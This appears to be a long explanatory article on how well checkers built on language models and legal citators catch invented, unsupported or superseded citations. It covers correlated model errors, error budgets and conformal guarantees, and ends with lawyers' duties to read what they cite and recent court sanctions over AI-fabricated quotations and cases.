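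Newer models are much better at recognizing that one document has replaced another, but an incomplete record can mislead them. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the small open model Gemma 4 26B. They used internet technical standards, known as RFCs, because the publisher's index lists which ones have replaced others.

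Each of the 48 main test items had an answer citing a replaced standard. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, but the researchers removed any sentence saying that one had replaced the other. They also wrote answers that a good judge should accept. Some cited the old standard in response to a question about a date before its replacement existed. Others cited a standard that a newer one had amended but not replaced, much as a court might limit a case without overruling it.

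When the judges also received a correct line from the index, they caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. A program that only checked the index would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge model | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record marked unverified | Record with a warning about gaps |
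|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini caught 23 outdated citations by comparing the documents, but only one when the record listed them as current. In most of their misses, the judges didn't mention that the record conflicted with the documents. When the researchers gave them a way to report such a conflict, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24, while the other judges rarely or never did.

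A model that consults a citator is in a similar position, because a missing flag may mean only that nobody has recorded the problem. The third column shows that even with accurate wording, the judges mostly treated a missing entry as evidence that the document was current.

Warning three of the judges about gaps in the record restored their correct flags, but also their false alarms. With the documents alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of the 48 standards that a newer document had only amended. It flagged none when given the record, and eight again when the warning was added. The record was correct for all 48, so the warning seems to have made GPT-5.5 ignore the record rather than weigh it against the documents.

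Some of those false alarms were reasonable. All four judges flagged an old standard after a newer one introduced version 1 of the same protocol. The index lists the old standard as still in force, but someone asking which document describes the protocol might well want the newer standard.

The test has only 24 deleted replacements, and the judges were always given the newer document. They also seem to have relied on how similar the two documents were, since every amended standard they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. Similarity is a good clue for internet standards, where a replacement often repeats much of the old abstract, but it would be a poor one in law, where the case that overrules a precedent usually has different parties and different facts.

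### Paxton's 94%

Companies that build citators with AI have published better figures than the researchers have. In 2024 Paxton AI announced 94% accuracy on 2,400 examples, which it said tested whether a case had been "overturned or upheld". But the examples are single sentences from a dataset that Zheng and colleagues published in 2021. Attorneys at the research company Casetext picked out sentences that overrule a case, and Casetext added randomly chosen sentences from its collection.

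Zheng and colleagues called this the easiest of their three legal tasks, because judges who overrule a case usually say so explicitly, with words such as "overrule" or "disapprove". *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests for language models, reuses the task. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) found that models do very well on it. The task doesn't test whether a model can find the right sentence in an opinion, connect it to the right case or check that it isn't from a dissent, all of which a citator has to do.

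Paxton's results also show that its tool wrongly marked about 10% of the other sentences as overruling a case. That is a higher false alarm rate than the 6% inferred for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of those sentences probably had nothing to do with overruling.

Paxton's second test was closer to what a citator does. The tool reviewed all the later opinions citing each test case and decided whether the case was "likely good" or called for caution. It was right 86% of the time and found 83% of the cases that called for caution. About 18% of the cases it labeled "likely good" should have carried a warning.

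That last figure depends on the mix of cases, and Paxton's scores imply that roughly half of them warranted caution. If only a quarter did, close to the share with warnings in LexisNexis's 2026 comparison, about 6% of the tool's all-clears and 27% of its warnings would be wrong. Paxton released a sample of its cases with the human assessments, so outsiders can check some of its judgments. But it chose the cases itself, and its announcement doesn't explain how.

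### Filevine's 14 silent treatments

Existing citators handle silent treatment worse than any other problem. In 2026, Filevine reported that its tool caught all 14 silent treatments in a set of cases, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none. It did not name the cases or explain how it chose them.

Filevine's method could plausibly find conflicts that other citators miss. According to Legaltech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), the lawyer highlights a passage in an opinion, and the software follows citations to that opinion and searches for others with similar reasoning, even if they never cite it. Language models then look for conflicts. The software could therefore connect a 1985 decision with a 2005 decision that contradicts it without mentioning it.

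The score of 14 to 0 is weak evidence of how well this works. If Filevine selected cases because KeyCite and Shepard's showed no warning, those two were certain to score zero. A tool that misses one silent treatment in ten would still catch all 14 almost a quarter of the time. The announcement also doesn't include the number of false conflicts the tool raised.

False conflicts are likely to be a problem because most opinions with similar reasoning agree. When Putta and colleagues compared 199,203 pairs of similar claims from different Supreme Court cases, their model found contradictions in about 1%. If a tool caught 90% of real conflicts among such pairs and wrongly flagged 6% of the others, about one in eight of its warnings would be right.

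John Rizner, who led the citator's development, confirmed that because it focuses on a single passage, a lawyer who checks one point in a long opinion might not learn that a higher court had reversed the case on another point. Filevine's chief executive thought that highlighting the whole opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but acknowledged that the company hadn't tested this. In the company's September letter, he wrote that the citator "isn't perfect".

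Rizner's comparison of the older services, Westlaw and Lexis, also needs a second look. He searched both for negative treatment of *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel* in reported opinions. Westlaw listed 28 opinions and Lexis 13, with an overlap of about 41%. These figures are consistent with 12 shared opinions out of 29 in total. If so, a Lexis user would have missed 16 opinions and a Westlaw user only one.

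For a test to be independent, someone with no product to sell should choose the precedents before running any of the tools. The sample should include cases that no citator has flagged. At least two lawyers should look for later decisions and statutes that undermine each case, without seeing the tools' results. The testers should then run every service on the same day, count false alarms as well as misses, and publish the list of cases.

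The overridden Supreme Court decisions in *Communication Breakdown* could supply part of such a test, because Congress overrode them independently of any citator. Filevine's collection had no statutes in September 2026, so its tool would probably have missed many of these overrides unless a later court had described them.

Other companies are keeping people involved, as vLex did. Legora, a Swedish company, is hiring attorney-editors as it plans what it calls an "AI-native citator", according to Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*.

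### Retracted papers

In science, the journal that published a paper decides whether to retract it and, if so, issues a notice. Retraction Watch collects these notices in a database, so a checker can look up a paper without interpreting anything. But readers may still find an archived copy that lacks the notice because it predates the retraction, or a Wikipedia article that still relies on the paper.

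A retraction notice on the copy makes a large difference to language models. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. The models had no web access, but all the retractions dated from before October 2023, early enough for the notices to be in the models' training data.

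GPT OSS 120B recognized 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Their answers often included the explanation that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. Thelwall had accidentally included three other retracted papers, whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", in a set of sound ones. The models gave the right answer eight times out of nine when given the full text of these three papers.

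Using several models together would have helped little. All three missed the same 125 papers, so together they recognized only 36 of the 161 (22%), compared with 29 for the best model alone. Thelwall thinks the models' overlapping training data may explain why their answers were so similar. The papers had also attracted a lot of attention online, so the models would probably do worse on obscure ones.

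Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 unretracted papers. Given the full text, the models wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.1% of the answers that followed the required format. Some of these reports were elaborate inventions, including a complete retraction notice that falsely alleged plagiarism.

Even when a model correctly recognized a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong. Gemma 3, for example, attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data. The journal's notice instead said the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing. The notice also mentioned concerns about the reliability of some data.

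A model can't make up for a missing notice by looking for mistakes in the paper. When Thelwall asked the models whether papers contained "clear errors" in their methods, they flagged most of the papers. Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of those it assessed in each journal. Flagging nearly every paper doesn't help identify the few that journals have withdrawn.

Retracted claims can also appear in answers that cite nothing. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of the open model OLMo 3 7B confidently repeating an invalidated scientific claim. Deleting the paper that made the claim from a search database would not fix this, and the same is true of an overruled case.

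Many findings lose their standing without a retraction. Other researchers may fail to reproduce a result, or a larger study may contradict it, but the medical indexes that Kirschenfeld described in 2016 had no equivalent of the legal citator labels "criticized" and "questioned". A correction notice is more specific than a retraction but harder to apply automatically. Like a partial overruling, it may affect only part of the source. If it changes one number in a paper, the checker has to know whether the claim depends on that number.

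## What combined checks can guarantee

A developer can run the existence, support and standing checks one after another, or use two tools for the same check. Some bad citations will get through either way, and what the developer can honestly tell users about them depends on the check.

If a program looks up the invented citation to *Harlan v. Reed* and finds a case with that name on the cited page, the developer can be nearly certain that the database contained *Harlan* on the day of the search. Checks of exact quotations are equally reliable, because the quoted words are either in the stored opinion or they aren't. The exceptions are mistakes in the database, such as scanning errors or the fake *Varghese* opinion that Westlaw and Lexis loaded. The near-certainty applies only to that database, so a failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented. A matching quotation may still come from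 a dissent.

The developer can offer only a detection rate for unsupported citations and for treatment that a later opinion states explicitly. If a checker caught 85% of unsupported citations in a test, it will probably catch about 85% of similar ones in the future. A reader can't tell from this rate whether the citation to *Harlan* is one of the 15% it misses.

Nobody can give even a rate for silent treatment or for unsearched sources. If a legislature changed the deposit rule and no court has mentioned it, citators that work from later opinions will all show *Harlan* as good law, no matter how many are checked. Filevine's search for conflicts between cases that never cite each other might eventually produce a measured rate for some silent treatments, but its 14 successes on cases Filevine chose don't provide one.

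### Using two citators

Mart and Kirschenfeld both advised lawyers to consult more than one service. A simple calculation shows how much the second one adds.

Suppose each of two citators misses a third of negative treatments. This is roughly the failure rate that Hellyer found for Shepard's and KeyCite, if a mislabeled treatment counts as a miss. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%. The general formula is

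both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one citator tells you nothing about the other. If the miss rates are equal, a correlation of 1 means that both always miss the same treatments. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.22, so both miss 22%. The second citator then recovers only a third of what the first one missed, instead of two-thirds.

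*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models and also gives limits on the share that both miss. That share can't be larger than the smaller miss rate, and it can't be smaller than *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 or zero, whichever is higher. For two citators that each miss a third, it could be anything from 0% to 33%. Hellyer's three-way totals don't show where Shepard's and KeyCite fall in that range.

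A second citator also adds its own false warnings. A lawyer who follows up every warning from either service has to read both sets.

### Why checkers miss the same things

Two checkers that draw on the same collection will share its gaps. According to Legaltech Monitor, Filevine's citator searches CourtListener's library along with some licensed material. Free Law Project's lookup service also uses CourtListener, so an opinion missing from that library could be missing from both tools.

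Shared data can also make a good checker unreliable. In the test of internet standards by Shah and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one of 24 outdated citations when it read only the documents, but 23 when it also saw a record that omitted the replacements for those standards. The same thing happened when the researchers deleted a different random set of replacements. A developer should therefore have the checker read the documents before it sees the record, then compare its results before and after.

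Language models from different companies share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

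The closest evidence on support checking comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one short text implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel, using the formula

effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ],

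where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number is about 2.2.

All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings, because a third of the items came from those on which the 100 people had disagreed most. Even so, nine votes for a citation are much weaker evidence than they appear.

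Using stronger judges doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The average correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07.

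A weak second judge can therefore reduce the errors that both judges share, but it leaves many more disagreements for a person to settle. Suppose a leading model is wrong on 8% of items and a small one on 34%, close to the averages in that study. Two leading models would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items and would disagree on about 6%. A leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 3.6% but would disagree on about 35%.

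Choosing models from different families also helped little in Gorbett and colleagues' study, which used small classifiers to judge whether claims were true from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would do better to measure how often a particular pair fails together than to choose models by family.

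Adding a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized grading models from two vendors. The language models also made nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors.

Voting among models can be less accurate than relying on the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often rejected that answer. A checker could instead warn whenever any model flags an error, which would catch more errors but produce many more false alarms.

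*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows mathematically that pairwise figures don't determine how many errors three checkers will all miss. Suppose each of three checkers misses 20 of 100 bad citations, and each pair misses 10 in common. If the same 10 citations fool every pair, all three checkers miss those 10. If each pair shares a different 10, at least one checker catches every bad citation. Finding the combined miss rate therefore requires counting the citations that all three checkers miss.

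Detecting errors that two checkers share usually requires human labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of them without labels. They give both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. A developer could do the same with "*Harlan* held that a late landlord forfeits the deposit" and "*Harlan* held that a late landlord keeps the deposit". The test can't detect the error if both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

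### Estimating what both citators missed

The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many turn up in the next catch. For citators, the formula is

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / overlap,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of negative treatments on the two lists.

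For example, the legal technology blog LawSites reports that John Rizner's search for negative treatment of *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel* found 28 opinions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41%. That overlap fits 12 shared opinions out of 29 found in total, while no whole number of shared opinions gives 41% of either list alone. The estimated number of opinions is then 28 × 13 / 12, or about 30, so the two services together would have missed about one.

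Westlaw had 12 of the 13 opinions on Lexis's list, or 92%. If it also found 92% of all the negative treatments, its list of 28 would imply a total of about 30. But 13 opinions is a very small sample, so even if every assumption behind the method held, Westlaw's true rate could plausibly be as low as 64%, which would put the total at about 44.

The method assumes that both services search the same body of opinions, that every entry on either list is a real negative treatment, and that whoever compares the lists matches the entries correctly. It also assumes that each service is equally likely to catch a treatment whether or not the other caught it. Citators are unlikely to meet this condition, because both can easily catch an explicit "we overrule" but have trouble with a vague footnote.

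In an invented example, 60 of 100 negative treatments are obvious and 40 are subtle. Each citator finds 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, and within each group their misses are independent. Each citator then lists 66 treatments, and about 52 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 83, which suggests that both citators missed about four, when they actually missed about 20.

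The estimate is therefore usually too low. It falls further short because silent treatments cannot appear on either list. False warnings, however, raise it. If eight of the 16 opinions that only Westlaw listed for *Engel* were not negative, the estimate would fall from 30 to about 22.

The estimate requires the number of cases that both citators flagged, as well as each citator's total. LexisNexis found that Shepard's and KeyCite marked nearly the same number of cases as no longer good law, 26 and 24 out of 1,000. The formula gives 26 bad cases in all if 24 were on both lists, but 52 if only 12 were.

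### An error budget

An error budget adds up the errors each check is likely to miss. Suppose that, of 1,000 citations, 30 are invented, 80 don't support their claims and 20 cite sources that a later document has overruled or replaced, and that no citation has more than one of these problems.

| Problem | Citations | Share caught | Expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 30 | 99% | 0.3 |
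| Source does not support the claim | 80 | 85% | 12 |
| Source superseded | 20 | 70% | 6 |
| Total | 130 | | 18.3 |

The checks reduce 130 bad citations to about 18 on average, though chance alone could easily make it 11 or 26 in a particular set. A perfect existence check would hardly change the total. Raising the support check from 85% to 95% would remove eight more bad citations, while raising the standing check from 70% to 85% would remove three.

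Adding a second support judge that also catches 85% of unsupported citations helps less if it tends to miss the same ones as the first. If the two judges' misses were independent, the number of unsupported citations left would fall from 12 to about two. If their misses had a correlation of 0.56, as the errors of the leading models did in Hossain and colleagues' study, between seven and eight would remain.

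The checks will also flag some good citations. If the three checks wrongly flag 2%, 10% and 5% of the 870 good ones, and these mistakes are independent, about 140 good citations will be flagged at least once. Someone then has to review about 250 flagged citations to remove 112 bad ones.

Errors in the inputs can make the budget badly wrong. If the standing check actually catches only 50%, four more superseded sources get through. If statutes have undermined another five cases without any court saying so, all five get through, and they don't appear in the table. A developer who reports "about 18" should give the measured catch rates behind that number and list the problems it leaves out.

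### What a clean audit proves

A developer can test the budget by having a human auditor check a random sample of the citations that passed. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. So if the auditor checks 300 citations and finds no errors, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the auditor finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 citations.

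A small audit can miss a checker's errors. In the example above, about 2.4% of the citations that pass are bad, yet an auditor who checked 100 of them would find no errors almost 10% of the time. The developer could then correctly claim an error rate below 3%, but shouldn't claim that the checker makes no mistakes.

The rule also holds only if the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only 80%, the limit becomes 3.75/*n*. In Sager's 1970s study, law clerks noticed errors at about an eighth of the rate that a dedicated researcher found in the same system. At that detection rate, 300 clean checks would show only that the error rate was below about 8%. An auditor who uses the same citator as the checker will also miss errors caused by that citator's omissions.

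The sample has to be random across documents as well. In İlter's audit of survey papers, two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabricated references. Checking 300 citations from three clean papers would give little evidence about the other papers.

### Setting a threshold with conformal methods

An audit measures the error rate of a finished checker, whereas conformal methods start with a target error rate and work out how strict the checker must be to meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied conformal methods to answers from GPT-4. They split each answer into separate claims and gave each claim a confidence score, for example by generating five more answers and counting how many contained it. They deleted every claim that scored below a threshold.

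To set the threshold, they labeled the claims in a set of calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, they found the lowest threshold that would delete all its false claims. They sorted these thresholds from lowest to highest. For *n* calibration questions and an acceptable failure rate α, the method uses the threshold in position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 50 questions and a failure rate of 20%, *k* is 41. A new question also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 50, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions in the ranking. The chance that the 41st threshold is high enough is therefore at least 41/51, or just over 80%. This guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are, although bad scores make the method delete more true claims.

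In the biography tests, the share of answers with no false claims rose from less than a third to about 80%, and about half the claims were kept. For example, GPT-4's biography of the journalist Michael Valpy no longer included his date and place of birth or a statement that he had been nominated three times for a literary award, but it still covered his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

The 80% is an average over questions, so the method can meet its target while failing on an important minority. If nine-tenths of the questions are easy and 98% of their answers contain no errors, the average will still reach 90% even if only 18% of the answers to the hard questions are error-free. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) addresses this by letting the threshold vary with the question. But its guarantee is different, because the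 system returns a set of possible answers, at least one of which should be correct.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other, the results had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of that variation came from the small number of test questions, but a developer who calibrates once on 25 questions could fall well below the target without knowing it.

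An answer with every claim deleted counts as a success because it contains nothing false. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore counted empty answers separately in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* They found that strict targets often left answers with too little information to be useful.

### A 90% guarantee that caught 37%

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to citations. A small model scores how likely each source is to support its claim. The researchers take calibration citations that people labeled as unsupported, sort them by score, and use the same formula to choose a threshold. The system then flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. With 99 unsupported examples and a target of 90%, the threshold would be the 90th lowest score.

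On new examples from the same dataset, the catch rates matched their targets of 90%, 94% and 98%. But the unsupported examples were easy, because each paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. Another dataset contained claims that people had labeled as unsupported even though the passages were on the right topic. The threshold set for 90% caught only 37% of these, and the one set for 98% caught 61%.

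The formula is correct, but it applies only when the new citations are exchangeable with the calibration citations, meaning that nobody could tell which group a citation came from. The harder citations did not meet this condition because their scores were much higher, so most of them were above the threshold. In the error budget, a support check that caught 37% of unsupported citations instead of 85% would leave about 50 undetected instead of 12.

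Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in conformal filtering. When they set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a different model, accuracy fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought accuracy back to the target but left many more answers empty.

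A developer can correct the threshold by labeling new examples from current use and recalibrating. The developer has to repeat this whenever users start asking different questions or the model that writes the answers is changed. Goo and colleagues note that recalibrating also increases the number of citations people must review.

Two other failures are harder to fix with a new threshold. The labels may be wrong. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) acknowledges this about its own labels, which came from a language model. If that model shares the checker's mistakes, the guarantee covers agreement with the model rather than actual support. The search may also miss the right document. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that this undermines the assumption that the evidence is there to judge. A conformal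 guarantee about support therefore can't cover an overruling opinion that the search missed.

### What a reliability statement should contain

Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers and got rates of unsupported citations from about 3% to 18%. The stricter checkers wrongly rejected many citations. Three of the checkers mostly agreed on which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. An error rate therefore means very little unless it is published with the checker's name and settings.

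Here is what a useful statement might look like for an invented legal checker.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Checker 4.1, with its judge model and settings named; tested October 2026 |
| Sources searched | Published state and federal appellate opinions through September 30, 2026 |
| Not covered | Statutes, unpublished opinions, silent treatment |
| Definition of support | The cited source supports the whole sentence |
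| Test sample | 2,000 citations chosen at random from users' drafts; people checked all of them |
| Invented sources caught | 59 of 60 |
| Unsupported claims caught | 136 of 160 |
| Superseded sources caught | 28 of 40 |
| Good citations wrongly flagged | 280 of 1,740 |
| Human labels | Two lawyers, who agreed on 93%; results for disputed citations given separately |
| Latest audit | 6 errors in 300 random citations that had passed |

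The counts matter because a percentage alone doesn't show how small the sample was. The checker caught 70% of superseded sources, but with only 40 examples the true rate could be from about 53% to 83%. The statement should also include how many citations the checker couldn't examine, for example because of a paywall, and whether the checker counted them as passed.

People have to check the whole sample, including citations that the tool passed. Otherwise the developer repeats the problem with Hellyer's sample, which could not include anything that all three citators had missed. The sample should also have the same mix of errors as ordinary use.

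If the product combines several checkers, the developer should publish how often all of them missed the same bad citation, because that number can't be calculated from their separate catch rates. Two support judges that each catch 85% of unsupported citations might both miss anywhere from 0% to 15% of them.

A conformal guarantee needs more entries, including the target, the number and source of the calibration examples, who labeled them, and the date of the last calibration. It also needs a list of the changes that would require recalibration, such as a different model, a new area of law or a new kind of user.

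## What people still have to check

A published error rate doesn't identify which of the citations that passed are bad, so people still have to read the sources. For court filings, professional rules make this the lawyer's job.

### The duty to read a case before citing it

Rule 1.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, the template for most states' ethics codes, requires competent representation, which includes "thoroughness and preparation". Kirschenfeld argued that a lawyer who cites a case without reading it almost certainly breaks this rule, though he could point to no court decision directly on the question. A California appeals court later held in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) that attorneys have a "fundamental duty" to read the authorities they cite to determine that they support the propositions they are cited for.

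The association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies the ethics rules to generative AI. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts may not have to reread every contract it summarizes. The opinion is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must review the analysis and citations before filing and correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority.

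Handing the job to an assistant doesn't satisfy the duty either. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) quotes the July 2026 decision in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*. A lawyer had used AI to add passages to an appeal brief during recesses in another trial. He meant his paralegal to verify the quotations, but she thought he had already done so, and fictitious quotations reached the court. The judges fined him $1,500 and wrote that the plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked. Although a paralegal can compare a quotation with an opinion as accurately as a lawyer can, the court held that the lawyer had to review the main authorities behind his argument himself.

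Several states adopted new rules in 2026 that differ in which checks they mention. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) offers judges an optional model rule requiring anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper to independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases or other fabricated material. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". An accurate quotation from a real case would satisfy the wording of both rules even if a court had since overruled the case, though the lawyer's older duties would still apply.

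California's new law, *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars any citation in a court filing that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified", as quoted by ComplexDiscovery. An earlier version required the attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Dropping "read and" probably changes little, because *Noland* already requires attorneys to read what they cite, and nobody can verify that a case supports a point without reading it.

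The law also requires reasonable steps to verify AI output. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* that the law firm Holland & Knight thinks this may mean confirming that an authority exists, remains good law and supports the point (the existence, standing and support checks).

### What a flag is worth to someone who reads anyway

In Kirschenfeld's samples, citators described negative treatment accurately about three-quarters of the time at best. He questioned whether a wrong label has value even as a warning to read the case, since competent lawyers will fulfill their duty to read it anyway.

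A citator is valuable because it can lead a lawyer to a later case, *Ortega v. Milne*, that they wouldn't find by reading the invented *Harlan v. Reed*. Kirschenfeld came close to this answer when he proposed using citators throughout the research as indexes of later authorities, instead of as a final check before filing.

Judging what the later case did is a different task. A lawyer can correct the citator's wrong labels by opening every negative entry, but this won't correct its omissions.

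Even imperfect labels help a lawyer decide what to read first. *Davis v. Beason* had 540 citing references in Shepard's, and hardly anyone would read them all to check one citation. But a label may also influence the reader's own judgment, as GPT-4o's verdicts may have influenced the TREC assessors who saw them before making their own. To avoid this, a lawyer who opens *Ortega* could read the passage about *Harlan* before looking at how the citator describes it.

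### What publishers promise and what they disclaim

Publishers have often advertised citators as if their results needed no further checking. Kirschenfeld quotes a LexisNexis brochure that explained lawyers' reliance on Shepard's as "a matter of trust", and KeyCite materials that promised users could "instantly verify" whether a case was good law. Kirschenfeld reports that Wolf and Wishart, in *Shepard's and KeyCite Are Flawed (or Maybe It's You)* (2003), considered such claims largely meaningless, if not misleading, and had anecdotal evidence that lawyers accepted them almost without question.

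In an August 2025 article, LexisNexis called Shepard's the "gold standard" and told lawyers to run all AI research through it. But it also told them to trust only linked citations, to treat even those as a starting point, and to vet every one before using it in a filing or in advice to a client.

The disclaimer is more accurate. A link shows that LexisNexis has a document with that citation, which is useful evidence that the case exists, but it doesn't show that the case supports the lawyer's sentence. The article lists three kinds of AI error: invented citations, real cases that the AI misdescribes, and invented quotations from real cases. Shepard's treatment labels are designed to catch a different error, reliance on a case that a court has overruled.

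### Real cases with invented quotations

In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit dealt with a brief written with CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw's owner. John Farris was appealing the longer sentence he received for a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. The lawyer then worked in that file for six hours. The court became suspicious partly because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

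Every authority the judges questioned was real, but three quotations were fake. One was attributed to the commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines and the other two to Sixth Circuit decisions. The judges looked for similar language elsewhere and found none, so these weren't real quotations credited to the wrong source.

The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It said the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. It said the court had rejected the increase in *United States v. Anthony* for lack of evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, but the defendant had conceded that point. The court had rejected the increase only because of how the trial court had counted the participants.

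The missing check was whether the cited sources supported the brief's claims. All three citations would have passed an existence check, and a citator doesn't compare a brief's sentence with the case it cites. A simple program could have caught the bad quotations by searching the cited sources for the quoted words. Catching the misdescribed holdings required someone to read the two opinions, though checking *Washington* would have taken only a few minutes because its outcome was the opposite of what the brief claimed.

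The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs. The judges warned that products from trusted companies can also produce errors, citing Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools.

### A check that the lawyer thought had happened

In a Los Angeles lawsuit over a fire-damaged house, lawyers for the insurer State Farm made the more basic mistake of citing cases that didn't exist. Opposing counsel found the errors and raised them in court in August 2026. The lawyer who had used AI then confirmed that there were seven such cases across eight filings, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*. The filings also gave the wrong names for some real cases or quoted passages that weren't in them.

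She had used a legal AI tool called Irys. She wrote that she had wrongly believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. Brinsa points out in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that Irys's current documentation describes citation checking as a separate function from case search, though this doesn't establish which version or settings she used. Her lead counsel said he hadn't known she had used AI.

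In this case, no one checked whether the seven citations existed. Looking them up in a free database would probably have shown a problem with every one. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $999.99. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that this was one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the State Bar.

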